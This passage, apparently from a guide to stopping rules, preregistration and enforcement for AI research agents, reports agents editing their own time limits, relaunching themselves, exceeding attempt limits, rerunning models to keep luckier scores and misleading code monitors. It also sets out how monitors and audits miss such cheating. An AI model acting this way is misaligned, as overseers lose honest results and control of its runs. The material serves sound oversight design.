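If Z takes the values 1.1, 2.0, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.2 at the five looks, an agent using 1.96 every time would stop at the second look, one using Pocock's limit at the third, and one using O'Brien and Fleming's limits at the fourth. Pocock's design stops sooner when an effect is large, but a final result of 2.2 fails under it, although the same result would pass in an experiment with no early looks. O'Brien and Fleming's final limit is close to the usual 1.96, so their design makes the final test only slightly stricter.

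Neither limit removes the exaggeration in results from experiments that stop early. If the true reduction is five points and the standard error at the first look is two points, the average measured reduction in experiments that stop at that look under Pocock's limit would be about 6.5 points.

These limits assume equally spaced looks, which real trials rarely manage. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming limits. But the committee that reviewed the data met on calendar dates, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. Gordon Lan and David DeMets responded with the spending function α(t), which states how much of the 5% the trial may have used up once it has a share t of its planned information. In the sycophancy experiment, t would be the share of planned runs that the agent has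 completed. Two common choices are:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

With 40% of the runs complete, the O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function allows a total false positive chance of about 0.2%, and the Pocock type allows 2.6%. Both allow 5% by the end. At each look, a statistician sets the limit so that the total chance of crossing any limit so far, if there is no real effect, equals α(t). If the agent first looks after 10 of 40 runs, t is 0.25 and the O'Brien–Fleming type gives a limit of 3.92. The team needs to fix the function and the total number of runs in advance, but not the number or timing of the looks.

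Someone who sees a promising trend can abuse this freedom by scheduling an extra look. DeMets and Lan report that even doubling the frequency of looks in this way changes the error rate very little with the usual functions, though a determined attempt could double the error rate in the worst case. An agent under pressure to find an effect may try harder to exploit this than a medical committee would. A script that schedules looks by the number of completed runs prevents this.

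### Who sees the interim results

In a large trial, someone other than the investigators usually examines the data at each look. The Greenberg Report, submitted to the US National Institutes of Health in 1967, argued for independent data monitoring committees. Typically, a statistician with no other role in the trial receives the data with the treatment labels and prepares a confidential report. The committee, made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome, discusses the report in a closed meeting. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, without revealing the interim results.

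Keeping interim results from the investigators while they treat patients protects the data still to be collected as well as the decision to stop. Investigators who knew which treatment seemed to be ahead might enrol different patients, judge symptoms differently or steer people towards that treatment.

The committee can let a trial continue after a result crosses the limit. In the propranolol trial, the test statistic reached 2.82 at the sixth look, above the limit of 2.23. Stopping would make a life-saving result public but leave open whether patients benefit from taking the drug for five years or more. After considerable discussion, the committee stopped the trial almost a year early. Another committee stopped the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial when fewer than 10% of the expected events had occurred, because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful.

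A team can copy the separation by sending each trained model to a scoring service that the agent can't read. At a planned look, the service would report the comparison to a named person, and the agent would learn only whether to continue. Being told to continue does reveal that the result hasn't crossed the limit, but with an O'Brien–Fleming limit the agent learns almost nothing from this early on. The arrangement also leaves a person in charge of the decision to stop, unlike a limit built into the agent's own code.

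### Looking at any time

With e-values, experimenters can check the results after every run without planning the number of checks or runs in advance. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game doesn't favour the bettor, and turning $1 into $20 is unlikely, so a large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

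The bettor can stake the winnings again on the next run, so e-values multiply:

M(t) = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_t

Each e-value must have an average of at most 1 given everything that came before. Ville's inequality then states that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(M(t) ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, bettors could quit on reaching $20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in such a game. The agent can therefore check the results as often as it likes, stop when the wealth reaches $20 and claim an effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the matching p-value as 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, capped at 1.

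In a simple bet, the agent trains a pair of models, one with each method, using the same seed, and counts a win if the new method reduces abandoned answers by more than five points. If the true reduction is five points and the noise is symmetrical, a win is as likely as a loss. Staking half the wealth each time multiplies it by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. Seven straight wins give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so the agent needs at least eight pairs to reach 20. Seven wins and one loss don't reach it in any order. In an experiment fixed at eight pairs, seven wins would be enough, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads only 3.5% of the time. The bet has a stricter requirement because the agent is free to look at the results at any time.

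*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied this bet to agents that revise their own prompts, comparing the old and new prompts on the same questions. In one setting, the answers were noisy and no real improvement was available. Agents that kept every change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes failed to help on fresh questions. With the bet, they accepted almost none. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so a run with 200 useless proposals could still accept up to ten on average.

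Hu and Tang are less optimistic. They point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test or reusing the same questions voids the guarantee. In their preregistered study, neither this bet nor the other rules they tried gave better final results than keeping whatever scored higher. The two studies measure different things, since a strict rule can prevent false claims of improvement without making the final prompt any better. When judging a new method, preventing false claims matters more.

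### Agents that run successive tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that uses e-values to let agents decide how many experiments to run on one hypothesis. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. It takes a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and tries to refute the null hypothesis that no such relationship exists.

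One agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. It can see the p-values of earlier tests and the names and descriptions of the data tables, but not the data. A language model rejects the proposal if it is not relevant enough to the main claim. A second agent then writes the code and calculates a p-value p, which the system converts to an e-value with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the e-values and stops when the product reaches 1/α or the agents have run all the tests they are allowed.

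In the ZAP70 example, the arithmetic fits κ = 0.5. The first test gave p = 1, which halved the starting wealth of 1. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, above the 10 needed for α = 10%. That total is only possible if the failed test also halved the wealth, as a p-value of 1 would. This penalty is a useful precaution, because an agent could otherwise abandon unpromising tests without losing wealth.

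Huang and colleagues measured false positives on data whose columns they had shuffled, and power on claims supported by published research or laboratory screens. The target false positive rate was 10%. Each cell lists three results, first for a collection of claims from six fields, then for interleukin-2, and then for interferon-gamma.

| System | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
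| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |
| A general coding agent | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38.3%, 1.0%, 2.0% |

Fisher's method is valid only if the tests are independent and the agent doesn't choose when to stop, so its higher power comes with far too many false positives. The relevance check matters about as much as the e-values, because a significant result on an irrelevant question adds to the evidence just as a relevant one would, and no stopping rule can detect this. The guarantee also fails if the agent calculates p-values badly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the false positive rate rose to 23% on the mixed claims and 78% on interleukin-2.

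Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the interleukin-2 task had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. As *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out, the system has so far worked only on existing databases, where running another test takes almost no extra work. The agents were also limited to three or five tests per claim, so the experiment gives little evidence of what they would do if they could run many more.

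*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from one claim to many. Its agents look for patterns in another AI model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Existing methods that relied on the agent's judgement had rates of 40% to 95%. To keep the rate at or below α when testing K hypotheses, an agent can report the k findings with the largest e-values if each e-value is at least K/(αk). With 20 hypotheses and α = 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, but five findings need only 40 each. Adding this step to the existing methods brought their rates down to around the 10% target, but they made 36% fewer true discoveries.

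DISCO, the new method in the same paper, recovers some of that loss by counting only the hypotheses the agent tested. This is safe only if the number of hypotheses doesn't depend too closely on the results. In one version, the agent that picks the next hypothesis therefore has no access to the detailed results, like investigators in a clinical trial. It sees only which of three broad ranges each hypothesis's evidence falls into, not the other model's answers, and it can't return to a hypothesis after three rounds of testing.

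### Separate limits for an agent

All these rules assume that the agent stops when it should. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early counterexample, a system from Sakana AI that wrote and ran its own machine learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. The developers had done little to isolate the system from the rest of the computer. Editing code was the system's job and the limit was in code it could edit, so there is no need to assume any wish to escape control.

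Written instructions can fail less noticeably. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) told Claude Code to make up to 20 attempts at beating a published method and to stop as soon as it succeeded. In one of eleven experiments, it hadn't succeeded after 20 attempts and continued to 38, even though it had titled its plan for the 20th "Final Comprehensive Approach". In others, it stopped at the first improvement, however marginal. Stopping at the first success is itself optional stopping, and with a noisy metric it would select for lucky results.

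Agents are also unreliable at deciding when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged that a failing source's results were useless, but they rarely stopped searching even after five such judgements. In most tests, telling them their budget only moved their stopping point to the deadline.

A specification needs several limits, because each one prevents a different problem.

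| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Overspending, or more training for the new method than for the baseline | Many short runs, with only the best reported |
| Wall-clock time | A stalled run that delays the verdict indefinitely | More runs in parallel on extra machines |
| Seeds | Adding runs until a gap appears, or choosing the luckiest | Changing the method between runs |
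| Submissions to the scoring service | Learning the hidden answers by trial and error | Shortcuts in the data, which survived every practical cap in the study by Wen and colleagues |
| Hypotheses | Testing many claims and reporting the one that passed | Repeated looks at one claim |

*CodeScientist* (2025) allowed five attempts per idea and a total cost of $10. Each round of debugging could use up to $1 of language-model use and 90 minutes of running time, with a hard limit of six hours for all rounds together. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the agent sets its own time limits, but only up to a ceiling it can't change.

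The number of hypotheses is harder to cap, since nobody knows in advance how many are worth testing. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the agent an error budget instead. Every test spends some of it, and every discovery earns some back. The rule, called LORD, sets the threshold for test t at

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) Σ γ_(t−τ),

where W₀ is the starting budget, the γ values are shrinking shares that add up to 1, and the sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries. In one illustration with α = 5% and W₀ = 0.5%, the first test has to reach p = 0.00027. It succeeds, so the threshold for the second rises to 0.00247. The second test's p-value of 0.048 would normally count as significant, but here it fails and the next threshold drops to 0.00057. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of reported discoveries were false, compared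 with 41% when every test used 0.05. The software updates the budget automatically, so the agent can't run an official test without paying for it.

Telling an agent to account for all its tests can also reduce false claims, but it can make the agent miss more real effects. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors. Without a stated threshold, four agents claimed to have found a useful forecast in 16% to 44% of the samples that contained no signal. Liu then told three of them to claim success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%. But where a weak signal existed, detection fell from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 59% to 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An ordinary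 statistical test with a correction for the number of predictors found 56% of these signals, with 8% false positives. Sol was far more cautious than the instruction required, so a script that applies a named test is a better choice than leaving the agent to interpret "5%".

### The stopping field

For the sycophancy experiment, the team fixes the number of runs at eight per method, each taking six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). With so few runs, checking the results early would save little computing time. The stopping limits for group-sequential designs are also too lenient when the agent has to estimate the noise from so little data.

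| Event or limit | Entry for the sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|
| End of development | After 20 tuning trials per trained method or 240 GPU-hours in total, whichever comes first; the agent then names one version of each method |
| Final runs | Eight pairs, one run per method with the same seed, in the listed order |
| Computing time | 96 GPU-hours for the final runs and 24 for repeats; development can't use either |
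| Wall-clock time | Seven days for the final runs |
| Submissions | One model per final run |
| Interim looks | None; the scoring service releases no test scores until the final runs have ended |
| Hypotheses | The one claim, with its two parts; the agent reports anything else as exploratory |
| Hardware failure | Repeat the run with the same seed, at most twice; a team member confirms the failure from the machine's log |
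| Unstable training | Test the last saved model, or the base model if the run saved nothing |
| Budget or time runs out | Report every finished run; the verdict is "inconclusive" if any of the eight pairs is incomplete |
| Early stop by the team | Allowed for any reason, by a named person who hasn't seen the test scores; the verdict is "inconclusive" |

The entry on hardware failure needs a human check because the agent could discard a bad run by calling it a crash. If it could label the three worst of eight runs as crashes and repeat them, the new method's average would improve by about 1.4 points without any change to the method.

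Running the pairs in order keeps the comparison balanced if the money runs out. Without a separate reserve, an agent that had seen poor results in development could use up the budget and turn a likely "not supported" into "inconclusive". It might do this unintentionally, by trying one more version. If the final runs end early, the team can pay for the missing ones, provided it decides to before anyone sees the scores. After that, any further runs belong to a new experiment with its own seeds.

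## Making the specification binding on the agent

The specification for the sycophancy experiment now fixes the claim, the verdict rule, the metric, the data, the baselines and the stopping rule. An agent can still misread it, lose track of it over several days of work, or overwrite the file. The team can add five layers of enforcement at different points in the experiment.

| Layer | Arrangement in the sycophancy experiment | When it works |
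|---|---|---|
| Hash or registry entry | The team publishes a dated fingerprint of the specification | Before the first run, and again when someone reads the report |
| Read-only files | The agent's account can read the specification but not change it | Throughout |
| Separate scoring | A machine that the agent can't log in to holds the test conversations and the scoring script | Each time the agent submits a model |
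| Code check | A monitor compares the training code with the specification and approves that version only | Before the final runs |
| Log audit | An auditor reads a record of the agent's commands and their results | After the final runs |

### Hashes and registries

A hash, the short code that identifies the base model's file in the specification, can also identify the specification itself. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and the method is designed so that nobody can, in practice, find a second file with the same hash. If the team publishes the hash before the first run, anyone who later receives the specification can recalculate it and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A third party, such as a public registry, should record the publication date, because people can set the clocks on their own computers.

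A hash or registry entry makes later changes to the plan detectable, but it can't stop the agent from departing from the plan or rule out an earlier, unreported run. Reviewers also often don't check these records. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

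The RegCheck program helps reviewers quickly compare a registration with a paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. For each item, the program finds the most relevant passages in both documents. A language model then classifies them as showing a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to tell, and the program links each result to the original wording. It handles each item separately because a language model that has just reported one deviation may be more likely to report another. In an invented example about a diabetes trial, the program flags that the kidney-function threshold for excluding patients has changed from 30 to 45, which a reader could easily overlook.

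Cummins and colleagues have not yet measured RegCheck's accuracy, although they found it very accurate in informal use. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* reports accuracy on a narrower task, comparing the outcomes that investigators registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with the results they later posted there. A language model detected 97% of the changes, and 95% of its detections were correct. Checking a trial cost between $0.13 and $1.80, depending on the model, whereas Goldacre's team needed hours for each trial.

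The task was fairly easy because the registry stores outcomes in separate fields before and after the trial. The sycophancy team can make its own comparison just as easy by requiring the agent to report under the same headings as the specification. An ordinary script can then compare the number of runs, the seeds and the GPU-hours, and people can compare the passages that need judgement.

### Sealed plans for hazardous research

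Scher proposed a registry for AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance, and ideally a journal linked to the registry would guarantee to publish the results whatever they were. Other researchers could then avoid repeating work that had already failed. Automated researchers might read thousands of negative results to help predict how AI systems will behave.

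Scher nevertheless concluded that the registry was probably not a very good idea. A failed experiment is weak evidence unless competent people ran it, so someone would have to review the submissions, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Researchers would also have to spend time writing up failures for a venue that their colleagues might not respect. Research agents have since made writing up failures much less work, but someone still has to judge whether the experiments were run competently.

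Scher also worried about hazardous information, meaning findings that could help someone cause harm. Listing hazardous research in a registry draws attention to it, but if the registry leaves it out, a newcomer could find dangerous topics by looking for the gaps. Scher partly discounted the concern about gaps because it would apply to any clear overview of the field. Researchers also shouldn't have to publish a dangerous result because they preregistered the study, but if they publish nothing, outsiders may guess what they found.

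Sealed registration could solve part of this problem. The team would publish only the plan's hash and the date. Outsiders would learn neither the topic nor the prediction, so the team's later silence would reveal little. The team could show the plan afterwards to everyone or only to a trusted reviewer. The sealed file needs to include a long random string, because outsiders may otherwise be able to guess its contents. A template with ten fields and four plausible entries for each has about a million possible versions (4¹⁰), and a laptop can hash them all in seconds and look for a match.

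A team could seal one plan predicting success and another predicting failure, then open only the one that came true. The registry would therefore have to show how many plans each team has sealed and require the team to open or account for every one by a set date. This matters more with agents, which can write hundreds of plans in a day. Sealing also gives up most of the benefits Scher hoped for, since nobody can learn from a result they can't read. Sealing makes the most sense for hazardous work, or for a company that wants to commit to a plan without telling competitors what it is testing.

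### Read-only files and drifting code

After the team publishes the hash, the agent can still edit its working copy of the specification. To prevent this, a team member's account can own the file and give the agent's account read-only access, so that the operating system blocks any edits by the agent. This is stronger than the safeguard in Karpathy's repository, which relied on a written instruction not to modify the evaluator. The protection fails if someone gives the agent administrator rights for convenience.

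File permissions protect the plan, but the agent still writes the code that is supposed to carry it out. The developer of ml-lab, a machine learning project, ran into this problem in *v4*, the project's first preregistered study, which tested whether a debate protocol could detect flaws planted in research methods. A locked file fixed the hypothesis, the metrics and the criteria for passing. During the work, changes to the code made it measure something slightly different from what the file specified. The difference was small enough to miss in code review, but it would invalidate the result if left uncorrected.

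The developer called this specification drift and considered it the study's most important finding. ml-lab now includes a mandatory check that compares the experiment's files with the plan during the work. This is one developer's short account and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common drift is.

In the sycophancy experiment, a small change to the scoring code could reverse the verdict. The specification counts refusals and unreadable replies as abandoned answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations, the model with the usual training abandons 280 answers and refuses 20 times, a rate of 30%. The model trained with the new method abandons 180, refuses 20 times and gives 100 unreadable replies, which is also 30%. If the agent rewrites the code to run faster and the new version skips unreadable replies, the second rate becomes 200 out of 900, or 22%. The new method now appears almost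 eight points better, although the locked plan hasn't changed and nobody has tried to cheat.

### Scoring on a separate machine

A separate scoring service, such as the one in the sycophancy experiment, also protects the metric from drift, because the agent can't edit the scoring script. If the agent misreports a score, the team still has the original from the service.

Separate scoring doesn't stop the agent from exploiting regularities in the data, as Wen and colleagues' agents did. It also doesn't show how the agent produced the model. If the agent trained the baseline for half the planned time, or replaced three of the eight listed seeds, the submitted files would look the same as those from a faithful run. Someone has to examine the training code to discover such changes.

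### Checking the code against the plan

Language models can compare code with a written description, but they miss many discrepancies. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between published papers and their code, mostly from AI research, using complaints that users had posted about the code and papers by researchers who had tried to reproduce the work. They then asked 22 language models to list the discrepancies between a paper and its code. The best two models each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies.

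The discrepancies that the models reported were usually real. In a closer study of 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and almost 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. However, the models found only 51% and 41% of the known discrepancies in those papers, respectively. A warning from such a check is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of warnings is weak evidence that the code follows the plan. If two checks each missed 53% of discrepancies independently, together they would miss 28%. In practice they would probably miss more, because similar models tend to miss the same discrepancies.

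The models did best when the paper described a step that was missing from the code, and worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. The sycophancy team may need to find just this kind of unmentioned step, such as a filter that removes difficult conversations from the baseline's training data. The team can make these steps easier to find by requiring the agent to declare every step that affects the data or the training, and treating any undeclared step as a violation.

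Published code is also harder to check than the code for one planned experiment. Half of the code collections in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study had more than 39,000 tokens, and the models did worse on longer inputs. Newer models may find more discrepancies. Still, the safest way to handle a number is to have the program read it from the locked specification, so that there is no second copy that could differ. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for making machine learning research easier to reproduce, found a paper that gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while its code uses 0.001. It also lists 238 contradictions between papers and code, although an agent helped find them and people have not validated the list.

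After the monitor checks the code, its approval should apply to the hash of that code. If the agent changes even one character, the scoring machine can reject the model until the monitor has checked the new version.

### Auditing the logs

An agent can run approved code more often than the plan allows, or run unapproved code. To detect this, the team needs a log of what the agent did, recorded by software the agent can't edit.

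Luo and colleagues found that logs and code helped an AI auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more with some faults than with others. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects from their two AI scientist systems, half with the fault and half without.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
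|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The improvement was largest when test data had been used in training, which an auditor can often see in the code. The published figures don't separate the effect of the logs from the effect of the code.

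The 74% would be less impressive in normal use, where most projects don't have the fault. Suppose 24 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. At the overall rates in the table, the auditor would find 19 of them and raise about 293 false alarms among the other 976, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct. A team could still use the auditor to choose which logs to examine closely, but not to disqualify runs automatically.

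Luo and colleagues also had to plant some of the faults themselves, because the two systems rarely or never misused metrics or trained on test data. For the training on test data, they edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may leave less evidence. But a current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025.

### Frozen papers in an alignment study

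The closest working example of all these layers in alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study done at Anthropic. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and inventing facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

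Before training, the agent had to write a short paper on its method without any results. The paper had eight parts:

- a descriptive title
- a neutral abstract that claims no outcome
- an argument for why the method should work
- a discussion of at least five related works
- the training objective, with its equation
- the sources of the data and how the agent constructs them
- the training settings
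- declarations about the use of other models and of benchmark data

The system froze the paper under a permanent identifier before anyone could see a result, and later published the same text beside the score. The agent therefore couldn't revise its explanation to fit the result.

Two monitors then examined the method. One read the code and rejected any method that used test data, or that took its training data from the agent or a larger model. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the run. The rule about omissions targets the undeclared steps that language models find hardest to notice. The evaluator scored only the exact code that the monitors had approved.

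The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, which returned only overall scores. One benchmark for each problem was hidden from the agents entirely. Its data belonged to a different user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' account from reading it.

Chen and colleagues publish an example paper about sycophancy. In its method, a model answers a question, receives a scripted objection such as "Are you sure?", and writes two replies, one that holds firm and one that gives in. Training then makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. The paper specifies a model with 2 billion parameters, one pass through the data and a learning rate of 0.00001, and states that the method uses no other models or benchmark data.

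This page describes the preferred reply as consistent with the evidence, but the abridged published version doesn't mention any check that the model's first answer was right. Without such a check, the method could produce the stubborn model that never changes an answer. The monitors might well approve it, because the code would do what the paper describes. A person who read the paper could raise the problem before training, but the agents produced 1,601 methods, and reading all the papers at ten minutes each would take about 267 hours.

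Unlike a full preregistration, these papers also contain no numerical prediction and no verdict rule, because the researchers had already built the rule into the evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. People chose the problems, benchmarks, metric and limits, and the agents chose the methods.

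By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). The best of about 150 attempts will look better than it is, but for all ten problems the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

The system enforced the rule on capability just as strictly, but the rule was lenient. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. With 200 to 300 test questions, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rule can exclude a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. Under the sycophancy team's two-point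 limit, a measured loss of ten points would be inconclusive at best.

### Cheating that the monitors found and missed

After the runs, Chen and colleagues audited the logs of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each part of each log from 1 (no suspicion) to 5 (the agent carried out a cheat), and the highest score became the score for the whole log. An agent that considered a shortcut and rejected it scored 3. A score of 4 or more counted as an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged log in full.

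The audit identified 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The others mostly involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or attempts to mislead the monitor about a forbidden step. One of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its problem. None was among the methods that the study reported.

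The reruns passed every check before scoring. The code was the version the monitors had approved, the paper still described it correctly, and the hidden data had not leaked. Running a method twice is good practice if the researcher reports the average, but it becomes cheating when the agent keeps the better score. The better of two scores exceeds the method's true performance by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The evaluator could remove most of the temptation by recognising the code's hash and averaging all its scores. The sycophancy specification avoids the problem by allowing one submission for each listed seed.

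The 2.4% includes only the cases the audit found, and nobody knows how many it missed. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it adds that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select its runs more carefully. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, a monitor before training and the final reviewer, so one blind spot could affect all three stages.

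If the audit found 78% of violations, as the auditor did in the test by Luo and colleagues, the true number would be about 50. This figure is only illustrative because the tasks and models differ so much. Planting known violations among the logs would give a better estimate of how many the audit misses.

People could also read a random sample of the logs that the audit cleared. If they read 100 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate among cleared logs was below about 3%, which allows for up to 46 missed cases among the 1,562. If they read 300 and found none, the limit would fall to 1%, or about 15 cases. The sycophancy experiment has only 16 final runs, so a team member can read all of those logs. An automated audit can cover the much longer record of development.

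## What a written specification leaves for the agent to decide

An agent that follows the sycophancy specification exactly still has to make choices that the text doesn't cover, and some of them can change the verdict. For example, the verdict depends on a 90% interval, but no field specifies how to calculate it. Suppose the measured reduction is eight points, capability has held up, and scores vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of four points. If the agent compares the two groups of eight runs, the interval is 4.5 to 11.5 and the verdict is "inconclusive". But the runs also form eight pairs that share a seed, so the agent could analyse the differences within pairs instead. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval is then 5.3 to 10.7 and the verdict is "supported". Both calculations are defensible and consistent with the plan.

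### Reproducing results from a description

One way to measure how much a description leaves open is to have someone repeat the analysis from the description alone. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with a 2014 article by Brady and Finnigan. The 73 human teams later tested that article's hypothesis about immigration and social policy. The researchers gave Claude Code and Codex the survey data and had them try to reproduce 72 published coefficients. They varied the other material from the research question alone to the full methods and code.

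Given only the methods text, Claude Code matched the published sign and statistical significance of 68.6% of coefficients, and Codex matched 77.8%. Claude Code reproduced the exact figures less than 1% of the time and Codex 1.1% of the time. With the original code, both reproduced them exactly. Small numerical differences rarely matter, but 31% of Claude Code's coefficients and 22% of Codex's changed sign or crossed the significance threshold, which could easily change a verdict.

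In the mismatches that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected, the main cause was four decisions about preparing the data. Neither the article nor its supplement documented them:

- how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the 1996 data on household income
- whether to count people outside the labour force as self-employed
- how to sort the education codes, which differed between survey years, into three levels
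- which country to use as the reference when the model gives each country its own baseline

The authors' archived code settled all four. Without it, the agents' choices changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000. An agent that overlooked the nonresponse code for income would treat people who hadn't answered as having an income of 999,996.

Even a full description of the statistical model wasn't always enough to reproduce the results. When Codex had the model and the published results, two of its five runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the figures, but others reproduced almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that some runs recovered the original software's routine and rounding, while others wrote their own version in Python.

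An agent may also fill a gap in a way that no human colleague would. In the main experiment, the agents had to decide how to use two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals. Claude Code's plans typically put both in the main model, but none of the 342 models from a sample of 20 human teams did. When both are included, each coefficient estimates the effect of one measure with the other held constant, which is different from what a model with only one measure estimates. A team used to human analysts might never think to rule this out.

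### Planned and delivered analyses

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the number of analyses in each plan with the number run. They counted planned analyses by multiplying outcomes by immigration measures. Human teams planned 9.8 analyses on average and ran about 1.8 times as many as planned. Claude Code planned 20.3 and ran 2.6 times as many. Codex planned 18.6 and ran about that number on average, but individual runs produced between 2 and 58 analyses, so some omitted most of the plan.

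The figure for Claude Code probably overstates how far it departed from its plans, because the count leaves out robustness checks and 90% of its plans proposed repeating the analysis with one country removed at a time. Extra analyses are harmless if the agent reports them all and keeps them apart from the main result, but they give an agent that reports selectively many results to choose from. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, of which about ten significantly favoured the hypothesis. A plan therefore has to list the analyses that the agent must report and assign everything else to a separate exploratory section.

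### How specific real plans are

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 choices that psychologists can exploit, from forming the hypothesis to writing the report. The list can serve as a checklist for judging preregistrations.

In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Marjan Bakker and colleagues scored 105 plans from OSF, a public registry, on 29 of these choices. A plan scored 0 on a choice if it left the choice open, 1 if it partly restricted it, and 2 if it allowed only one reading. To score 3, it also had to state explicitly that the researchers would do nothing else. For example, to score 2 on outliers, a plan had to define them objectively and give a method for dealing with them.

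About half of the plans used a form with little guidance, and their median score was 0.57. The others used a 26-question form that staff checked for completeness, and their median was 0.81. The best plan in the sample scored 1.47. Even with the detailed form, 58% of plans didn't mention outliers and 90% didn't specify the software or method of estimation.

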